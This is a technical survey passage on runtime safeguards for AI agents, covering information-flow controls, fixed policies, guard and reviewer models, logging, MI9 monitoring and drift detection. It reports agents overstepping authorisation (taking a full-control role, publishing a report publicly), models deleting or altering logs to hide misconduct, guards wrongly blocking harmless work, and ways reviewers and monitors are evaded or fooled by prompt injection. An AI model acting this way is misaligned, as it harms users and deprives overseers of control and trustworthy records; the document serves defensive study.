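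FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. It stores the emails in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools writes the summary, which goes into another variable. The main model then calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of that variable. The decision to send and the choice of recipient rest on trusted data, so a policy can allow the call even though the content is untrusted. The main model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question about text stored in a variable. An attacker who controls the text can influence only that answer, and the company can decide whether to accept the risk.

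With these policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the policy checks switched off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3%. Costa and colleagues do not claim that FIDES stops indirect leaks. For example, if an agent contacts one supplier when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, anyone who can observe the calls learns something about the figure.

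CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates instructions from data. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A quarantined model without tools processes any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the policies before running it. Hostile text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

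According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance when CaMeL was applied to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists.

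Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. In their demonstration, every agent runs CaMeL, and a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A hidden instruction in the applicant database says to email the data to an outside address. The agent that reads the database and the agent coordinating the work both treat its contents as untrusted. But the coordinator then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction and emails the data to the outside address.

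The team's extension sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. These are averages over five models, and two older models account for most of the successful attacks. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the benchmark did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

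Labels can also follow files. Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and the text of a command often doesn't show which files it will open or which servers it will contact. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files and records what the command does. The system keeps the changes only if the policy permits everything the command did, and it holds each outgoing request until the engine has checked it. This puts the delaying tactic of edit automata into practice.

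In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file and then runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload. Copying the inventory passes its "sensitive" label to the report, so Tether blocks the second upload. It would also block that upload if the agent had moved the inventory through several temporary files first.

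### Incomplete rules and blocked work

Fixed rules can be written to address critics' objection that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A system can deny anything that no rule permits, so that a gap in the rules leads to a refusal. Rules can also cover whole categories. In AgenticRei, for example, a single rule prohibiting access to health information also covers any new type of record that somebody classifies as health information.

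The rules can also be wrong. AgenticRei's published payments policy, taken by itself, would block even small payments made without treasury approval, because no rule permits them. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that Tether's 24-rule policy has seven general properties, including that data marked "secret" never leaves the machine or its local network. The proofs hold for command sequences of any length, but they assume that Tether has correctly identified what each command did and that someone has labelled the right files.

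Writing rules also takes effort. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that policies as detailed as theirs require expertise in both governance and logic. Sapien has a model write the policy, but this takes time. On Toolathlon, an average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took up about two-thirds of the total time. A vague request, such as Andrew's question about moving up the gym's waiting list, also produces a loose policy.

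In practice, the strongest objection to fixed rules is that they block useful work. Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. Some of the failures had trivial causes. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Whether an agent recovers from a wrong refusal depends on whether it has another way to complete the task. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. Refusals were rarer on AgentDojo, but they often blocked the one call that the task required, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

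Tether blocked all 344 attacks but wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one coding-agent benchmark and 5.0% on another. On the first benchmark, a monitor based on a language model stopped 35% of the harmless runs and missed 13% of the attacks. About two-thirds of Tether's false alarms came from changes to protected system files that the task had not called for, and some operators would want to review those anyway. The comparison favours Tether because the tests included only runs in which it could trace and model every action. It can block database queries and background programs outright, but it cannot follow what happens inside them.

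Blocking some tool calls can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small fixed checks on tool arguments and database state. The checks raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because some forbidden actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible.

Fixed rules are weakest where the harm lies in the meaning of a text. A rule can ensure that the agent sends one email, to the right person, after reading the right document, but not that the email describes the document honestly. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of a text.

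## Checking text and actions with a second model

A second model can assess what a fixed rule cannot, such as whether an email describes a document honestly. Coding agents now use these evaluation-layer checks for many of the decisions that users once made by clicking "approve".

If the check returns a score, the operator sets the threshold at which the runtime intervenes. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases that the check catches, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.

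### What the check reads

A check can start with the user's request. Llama Guard, a family of small models from Meta, sorts messages into categories of harm, and the runtime can refuse any request that falls into a forbidden one. Models like this were trained to recognise harmful content in chats, and they are much less reliable at recognising harmful actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on tool calls from AgentDojo, where Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of the unsafe calls and Qwen3Guard caught 2%.

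Documents and tool results can also be checked before they reach the agent. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking permission for each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a suspicious web page or file still reaches the agent, but with a warning to keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does little harm, and the threshold for flagging content can be low. LlamaFirewall, an open-source system, ends the task when it detects an injection, so each false alarm stops a legitimate task.

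A check on a proposed action can use more information than a check on text. The reviewer in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the tool's definition, the complete arguments and notes on the call's effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block" without a score, so the wording of its instructions sets the threshold for blocking. A block ends the run, and a timeout or an invalid answer counts as a block.

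Finally, a check can examine the agent's output. *guardscope* lists tools that scan an agent's code for security flaws, and Presidio, which removes sensitive data from traffic to and from tools. A check like this can correct a text without blocking it. But if the office-supplies agent reports that it has ordered 1,200 boxes of paper, a check on the report comes too late to stop the order.

Operators can set a numerical threshold by choosing a limit on the false-alarm rate. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) run their guard on sessions known to be safe, record the highest score in each, and sort the results. With 99 safe sessions and a limit of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score, which five of the sessions reach. The limit holds only for work that resembles those sessions. The team calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, where it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the safe sessions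 held back for testing. With the same thresholds, it flagged 9.8% to 29.4% of safe sessions on three other benchmarks.

### Patterns, small classifiers and large reviewers

The fastest checks are fixed ones, such as searching for a known phrase or testing that a command is valid. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of checks that run before an action, puts their running time at microseconds to milliseconds, with no call to a model. Fixed checks work well on text with a set form, such as a credit card number, but badly on attacks, as Google's refund demonstration showed.

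Lin and colleagues compared several model-based guards. GuardAgent and SafePred use a general language model to reason about each action. The others in the table are models trained as guards, including DreamGuard, a small network that works on another model's encoding of the text. The percentages are for whole sessions, so a single false alarm makes a harmless session count as a false positive.

| Guard | AgentDojo: harmful caught / harmless flagged | Agent Security Bench: harmful caught / harmless flagged | Seconds per call |
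|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 77% / 29% | 74% / 14% | 0.02–0.03 |
| PolicyGuard | 37% / 25% | 54% / 2% | 0.06–0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% / 6% | 16% / 0% | 0.13–0.45 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 77% / 20% | 25% / 2% | 0.8–1.2 |
| GuardAgent | 58% / 31% | 46% / 4% | 5.3–7.0 |
| SafePred | 34% / 5% | 38% / 1% | 7.3–19.4 |

The slow guards were no more accurate than the fast ones. Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. AgentDoG 1.5 caught three-quarters of the harmful sessions on one benchmark and a quarter on the other.

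The delays add up because a check on actions runs before every call. Over a task of 200 calls, a guard that takes six seconds per call adds 20 minutes, while DreamGuard adds about five seconds in total. The six-second guard would also be slower than the agents' own model in the healthcare deployment described earlier, which answered within three seconds.

A large model can still make a good reviewer. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 judged 94% of AgentDojo tool calls correctly. Specialised training enabled the paper's own guard, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, to judge 96% correctly. On calls from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-5.4 scored 69% and the guard 74%.

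### Judging single tool calls

Some checks on actions are designed to catch mistaken or careless steps, not attacks. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites by their consequences. Searching a site is safe. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, since the user can reverse it and it affects nobody else. Sending an email or deleting an account is high-risk, because the effects reach other people or are hard to undo. By this definition, the gym cancellation was high-risk, although it involved no attacker.

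Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Extra reasoning made the models more accurate overall but often worse at spotting high-risk actions. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on the labelled examples raised its recall on these actions from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90% of them on new websites of the kinds it had trained on, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which its training did not include. A typical error was to judge a button by its label, such as rating "Checkout" as high-risk when clicking it only opened the next page. Even 95% recall would let through one high-risk action in 20, which WebGuard describes as intolerable for payments and legal commitments.

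Mou and colleagues extended the problem to hostile text. Their guard, TS-Guard, reads the request, the history and the proposed call, then judges in turn whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe. General models often confused the last two. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in the AgentDojo runs, but the published counts imply that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones, because it often treated the presence of an injection as a sign that the call was unsafe. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

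The runtime then passes TS-Guard's analysis back to the agent, which can choose another action. In the team's tests, this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under prompt injection attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. A guard can raise completion because a successful injection diverts the agent from its task, and a good refusal returns the agent to it. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 56% of the time without a guard, and the agent completed 27% of its tasks. Ending the run at each alarm cut the attack success rate to 1% but lowered completion to 21%. Returning the analysis also cut the attack success rate to 1%, but raised completion to 43%. The explanation helped as well as the refusal. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety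 rating.

StepGuard, published in August 2026, addresses the tendency to flag too much or too little. On one set of tool calls, AgentDoG judged 99% of the unsafe calls correctly but only 27% of the safe ones, while an untrained four-billion-parameter model judged 22% of the unsafe calls and 99% of the safe ones correctly. To teach the guard what makes an action unsafe, its designers generated sets of runs with an identical history, after which the agent takes the risky step in one run, refuses in another, and finds a safe way to continue in a third. They added harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. During training, they gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately at the time.

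On AgentDojo and a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's task completion fell by 2.8 points. It was only slightly more accurate than TS-Guard at judging single calls (84.8% against 84.0%), but scored much higher on complete runs (83.0% against 71.5%). StepGuard did less well when the harmful request came from the user. On AgentHarm, it cut the agent's score for completing harmful tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 71% to 53%. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the guard.

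### Reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It sorts actions by risk before any model reviews them. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project run without review. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a reviewer model. The reviewer applies more than twenty plain-language block rules and checks whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. In one incident from the company's log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

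The review has two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

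OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a Codex agent works freely within its sandbox, while a separate Codex agent reviews requests to go beyond it. The reviewer's policy requires it to deny actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations or searching for credentials. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this process with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

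On artificial test cases, the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed that the additional misses were minor. These results don't show that the Codex reviewer catches overreach better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real sessions.

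Outside researchers obtained much worse results by making the user's request ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope, and assessed 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions, never reached the reviewer, and agents could often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. But the reviewer also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, and it blocked 32% of the authorised ones. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, but they show how far a reviewer's accuracy can fall when nobody has said exactly what the agent may do.

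Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since that April test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and that the reviewer's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after changes. Anthropic also compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, but Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests.

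Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no reviewer, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the agent's own model. The reviewer made more difference in Codex, where 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, would like more independent confirmation of the Claude result.

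### False alarms when harm is rare

An error rate of 1% sounds small until it applies to a great many harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful actions. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,990, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of actions that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

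rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%.

Raising recall to 100% would add only about one extra catch every two days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The other remedy is to review fewer harmless actions. In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox handled all but 7.2% of actions. The second row of the table assumes that the company routes the same share to its reviewer, and that this share includes nine of the 10 harmful actions. The third row replaces the reviewer's error rates with those Anthropic measured for its two-stage process, 83% recall on overreaching actions and 0.4% false positives.

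| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Review the riskiest 7.2% | 7,200 | 8.6 | 72 | 11% |
| The same, with two-stage error rates | 7,200 | 7.5 | 29 | 21% |

Routing removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the reviewer also catches about one fewer harmful action a day. The real figures would probably be less favourable, because the harmless actions that still reach the reviewer are the ones that look most like harmful ones. The sandbox or fixed rule that handles the other 92,800 actions also has to make them safe, since no model will check them. Overall recall is the reviewer's recall multiplied by the share of harmful actions that reach it. Ji and colleagues found that this share was the weak point in file-cleanup tasks, where auto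 mode missed 93% of the unauthorised actions.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the runtime does next. If a person spends three minutes on each, 1,000 alarms a day take 50 hours to review, and the reviewers will soon approve requests as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. If each alarm ends the task, long tasks rarely finish. At a 1% false-positive rate, a harmless task of 200 actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In auto mode, the agent receives a reason with each refusal, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to a person.

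In some tasks, an agent has no easy alternative to an action that the guard refuses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested guards on agents that act in physical settings, identifies false alarms as the main reason that guarded agents failed at safe tasks. An unguarded agent completed 62% of the safe tasks. Completion fell to 59% with a guard that flagged 3% of harmless instructions, and to 45% with one that flagged 27%.

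### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistakes

A reviewer that reads the same hostile text as the agent may be fooled by the same attack. Suppose an injection fools the agent in 5% of attempts and the reviewer misses 5% of harmful calls. If the failures are independent, 0.25% of attempts succeed. If the same text fools both models, up to 5% could succeed, the same rate as with no reviewer.

Anthropic reduces the overlap by limiting what the reviewer receives. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Hostile text usually arrives in tool results, and the agent's explanations might sway the reviewer towards a bad decision. If a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to a website, the reviewer never receives the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask the agent to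 send them there. Leaving this material out also improved the reviewer's results on overreaching actions.

The drawback is that the reviewer has less information. When the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer cannot determine whether the number came from a search or the agent invented it. Some hostile text can also reach the reviewer indirectly, since the agent may copy part of a web page into the arguments of a call.

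Limiting the input does not prevent errors of judgement that both models tend to make. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent that overreaches makes the same mistake. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

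OpenAI's human and automated attack tests also found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. A reviewer of single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Detecting that harm requires a monitor that follows the whole session.

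### What to leave to a second model

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that a requirement suits a runtime check if the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear, people can tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the action afterwards would be too late. For a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive orders" passes this test easily, but "supplier rankings should be fair" does not, and Koch assigns it to the system's design, audits and human review. A second model would have little to do in either case, because ordinary code can enforce the first rule and a model's verdict on the second would be open to dispute.

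A second model is most useful when a competent person would recognise the harm at once but could not have described it in advance. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. Each action was a plausible way to finish the task, and recognising the problem meant comparing the action with what the employee had asked for. A fixed rule could forbid that website or that role, but the next agent might choose another.

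Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which the reviewer is supposed to block even if the user asks for them. But this depends on the reviewer classifying the action correctly, which it can fail to do. A network policy that blocks every unapproved destination doesn't depend on that classification.

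## Monitoring whole sessions and stopping an agent

OpenAI encountered harm that builds up over many steps with a model built to work for long periods. After several incidents, the company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards around the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI argues that safety over long tasks means asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether to allow each action. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. But the company already knew about these failures, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

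Monitoring a whole session requires a record of everything the agent did and a way to stop the agent partway.

### What to record

Suppose the office-supplies agent has ordered 1,200 boxes of paper and the company wants to know why. Each kind of record contains a different part of the answer.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the documents in them | Whether a hidden instruction or a vague request came first |
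| Tool calls and their arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| Tool results | What information the agent had, and whether the action took effect |
| Identities of the agent, its user and any agent that delegated the work | On whose authority it acted |
| Memory writes | Whether something saved in an earlier session caused the error |
| Decisions by rules and reviewers, with version numbers | Which control let the order through |

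OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software monitoring, defines fields for most of these. By default, it leaves out the content of prompts, tool arguments and tool results. A company that logged with the default settings would see that the agent had called the ordering tool, but not how many boxes it had ordered.

The standard omits content because it is often sensitive. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 scenarios each to measure how much private data ends up in logs. In the wider benchmark, an agent typically had access to 29 confidential fields, such as diagnoses or salaries, and needed only three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed unneeded data to outside tools in 74% of scenarios, and such data appeared in the logs in 85%. The figure for logs was higher because they included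 the model's reasoning, which mentioned details that the model then did not send. For all five models, private data reached a tool or a log but not the final answer in more than 65% of scenarios.

For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with only a reference to it in the main log. An engineer can then investigate a slow response without reading a customer's medical history. Masking private data in the log is another option, but it can destroy evidence. For example, if the software masks every email address, investigators can't tell where a leaked file was sent.

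The agent must not be able to edit its own record. One of OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), was that some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. In the cases that *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected, by contrast, no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Such monitoring depends on keeping the logs out of the agent's reach, usually with an append-only log in a separate environment, where the runtime can add entries but the agent cannot read or change them.

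### The six mechanisms of MI9

Wang and colleagues developed MI9 at the bank Barclays. The first of its six mechanisms is a risk index that determines how closely the system monitors each agent. An assessor scores 12 capabilities from 0 to 3, with four each for autonomy (such as planning in several steps), adaptability (such as changing strategy after feedback) and continuity (such as keeping memories between sessions). The index is the total divided by 36. An office-supplies agent that scored 12 points would have an index of 0.33, which falls in the second of four tiers. The index mostly measures an agent's capabilities rather than its access, so raising the agent's spending limit from $500 to $50,000 would change its score little, if at all.

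The telemetry records cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading a memory; actions, such as calling a tool; and coordination, such as starting a helper agent. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses a similar division. How much MI9 can record depends on the agent's software. Some toolkits report each planning step, while others expose little beyond the actions.

Authorisation monitoring rechecks permissions when an agent's goal or risk level changes. For example, if a retail banking agent tries to configure computer systems, MI9 revokes its administrator rights and leaves it with read-only access. When one agent delegates work to another, MI9 tracks which agent passed on each permission and sets the permission to expire.

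The conformance checks are state machines like the one that blocked outside email after an agent had read a customer record, but with time limits. In one example, a bank transfer starts a 60-second clock, and the rule reports a violation unless a manager approves in time. The money may already have gone by then, unless the runtime holds the transfer while it waits for approval. Wang and colleagues say that log entries arriving out of order can make the engine miss a violation but never report a false one. That claim seems too strong for rules with deadlines, because if the manager approves in time but the log entry arrives late, the rule will report a missing approval.

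Drift detection compares an agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour when pursuing the same goal. A large difference is a reason to look more closely but is not in itself a violation.

The last mechanism, graded containment, has four levels:

1. The agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more records and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed them.
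3. The agent loses some of its tools, or gets read-only versions of them.
4. The agent moves to a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no effect.

Wang and colleagues reserve termination for emergencies because a sudden stop can do damage. A trading agent that stops halfway through a series of trades may leave the bank exposed to a price change. In their trading example, unusual trades lead to closer monitoring, an attempt to trade an unauthorised product leads to tool restrictions, and a position above 150% of the limit leads to isolation. A fixed rule that refuses the trade at 100% of the limit would be better than isolating the agent at 150%. If the alarm was false, somebody must also identify and redo the work that the isolated agent only appeared to complete.

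### Tests of MI9 and a newer monitor

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, where it detected 99.81% of violations. Two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%, but they lacked the records of agents' reasoning that MI9 used. MI9 was much less effective at stopping violations, blocking 57.8% of attempts before they were complete. Wang and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0.0121%, but this is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless cases that MI9 flagged.

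The test used synthetic scenarios rather than agents doing real work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the governance logs, and Flash scored them. A model is likely to recognise a violation that another model wrote. Real logs have missing entries, badly described goals and harmless oddities, so synthetic scenarios cannot show how often MI9 would interrupt ordinary work, how long it would take to react, or whether an attacker could learn to avoid it. The scenarios also matched MI9's design poorly. It targets problems such as skipped approvals and growing permissions, but the published breakdown includes 148 cases of model inversion (extracting private training data from a model) and only nine of privilege escalation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems and against attacks on MI9 itself.

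For a more realistic test, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, replayed recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. Their monitor has two stages. Fixed rules select pending actions that deserve attention, such as an outbound transfer after the agent has read sensitive data. A second model then reads the recent history and judges whether the action is benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and in live use the monitor would then block the action and end the agent. On 149 test runs, 81 of them unsafe, the results were:

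| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Model reviews per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Review only actions the rules select | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

With the rules in place, the second model processed 69% less text, but the rules also skipped some actions that mattered. In two runs, the harmful step was a click in a web browser. The log recorded the button only as a number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked.

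The detection rate also depends on how refusals are counted. The two-stage monitor flagged 14 of the 59 unsafe runs it caught only because Anthropic's safety filters refused to let its model read the log. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, which is a sensible way to fail closed. If they had ignored the refusals, the rate could have been as low as 55.6%. The false alarm rate varied too, reaching 24.2% on a separate set of runs. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the monitor caught all 20 attacks without a false alarm, but the harmless runs did not include legitimate sensitive operations, which are the hardest to tell apart from attacks.

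### Baselines and drift scores

A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, for example what share of its calls goes to each tool. A drift score measures how far recent behaviour has moved from it. MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this, and *Qualixar OS* (2026), a platform for running agents, gives the formula. If pᵢ is tool i's share of calls in the baseline, qᵢ is its recent share and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

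JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The score is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. Suppose the office-supplies agent has three tools:

| Tool | Baseline | Ordinary week | This week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a catalogue | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Place an order | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Send an email | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Drift score | | 0.002 | 0.106 |

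For this week, the first sum in the formula is 0.117 and the second is 0.096, so their average is 0.106. If ordinary weeks never score above 0.01, the company might set the threshold at 0.03, and this week's score would trigger an alert.

The agent might be emailing the company's price list to an attacker, but it would get the same score if the purchasing manager had asked it to request new quotes from every supplier. MI9 tries to avoid such false alarms by keeping a separate baseline for each goal. That creates a weakness, since a hijacked agent could declare a new goal to escape the old baseline. MI9 therefore accepts a new goal only if it fits the agent's behaviour and outside information. A work order from the manager would be stronger evidence than anything the agent reports about itself. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes a related approach and reports that model-based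 monitors detected drift in completed AgentDojo runs better when they also received a profile of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits.

The threshold matters as much as the formula. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly on each class of scenario to measure its normal variation before treating any change as drift. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), ten healthy agents scored between 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold, and seven altered ones scored at least 3.3 times the threshold. With a different calibration method, three of the healthy agents scored above 1.2 times the threshold, so the monitor would have flagged them. An operator also can't just copy a threshold from another system. *Qualixar OS* uses a threshold of 0.877 to check the models that grade its agents' work, and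 the email-heavy week above would score far below it.

Drift detection can give an early warning. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compared a drift score with a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. At a false-positive rate of 5% or less, the drift score gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the count. The simulation favoured the drift score, because the agent's harmless actions changed first in every drifting run. Some harmful behaviour happens without that earlier change. If the office-supplies agent orders 1,200 boxes in a single call instead of 12, the score doesn't change because the shares in the table stay the same.

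### The time between an action and a stop

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second, the monitor raises an alert after one minute, and a person decides to stop the agent 30 minutes later. If nothing slows the agent down in the meantime, it can take

2 × 60 × (1 + 30) = 3,720 actions.

An agent that waits for its model before every call is usually slower than this, but one that runs scripts or several helper agents can be faster. Nearly all of the 3,720 actions come after the alert, so an automatic response to the alert matters more than a faster detector.

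| Response at the alert | Actions before the alert | Actions while a person decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a person only | 120 | 3,600 | 3,720 |
| Slow the agent to one action every 10 seconds | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Pause the agent | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Halving the detection time would prevent only 60 actions, while an automatic pause prevents 3,600. The person then decides whether the agent may resume, and a false alarm means half an hour of lost work. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models works similarly: the user can examine what happened and let the model continue. Even the fastest of these responses comes too late to stop the first 120 actions. If any of those could do serious harm, the company needs a check before the action runs.

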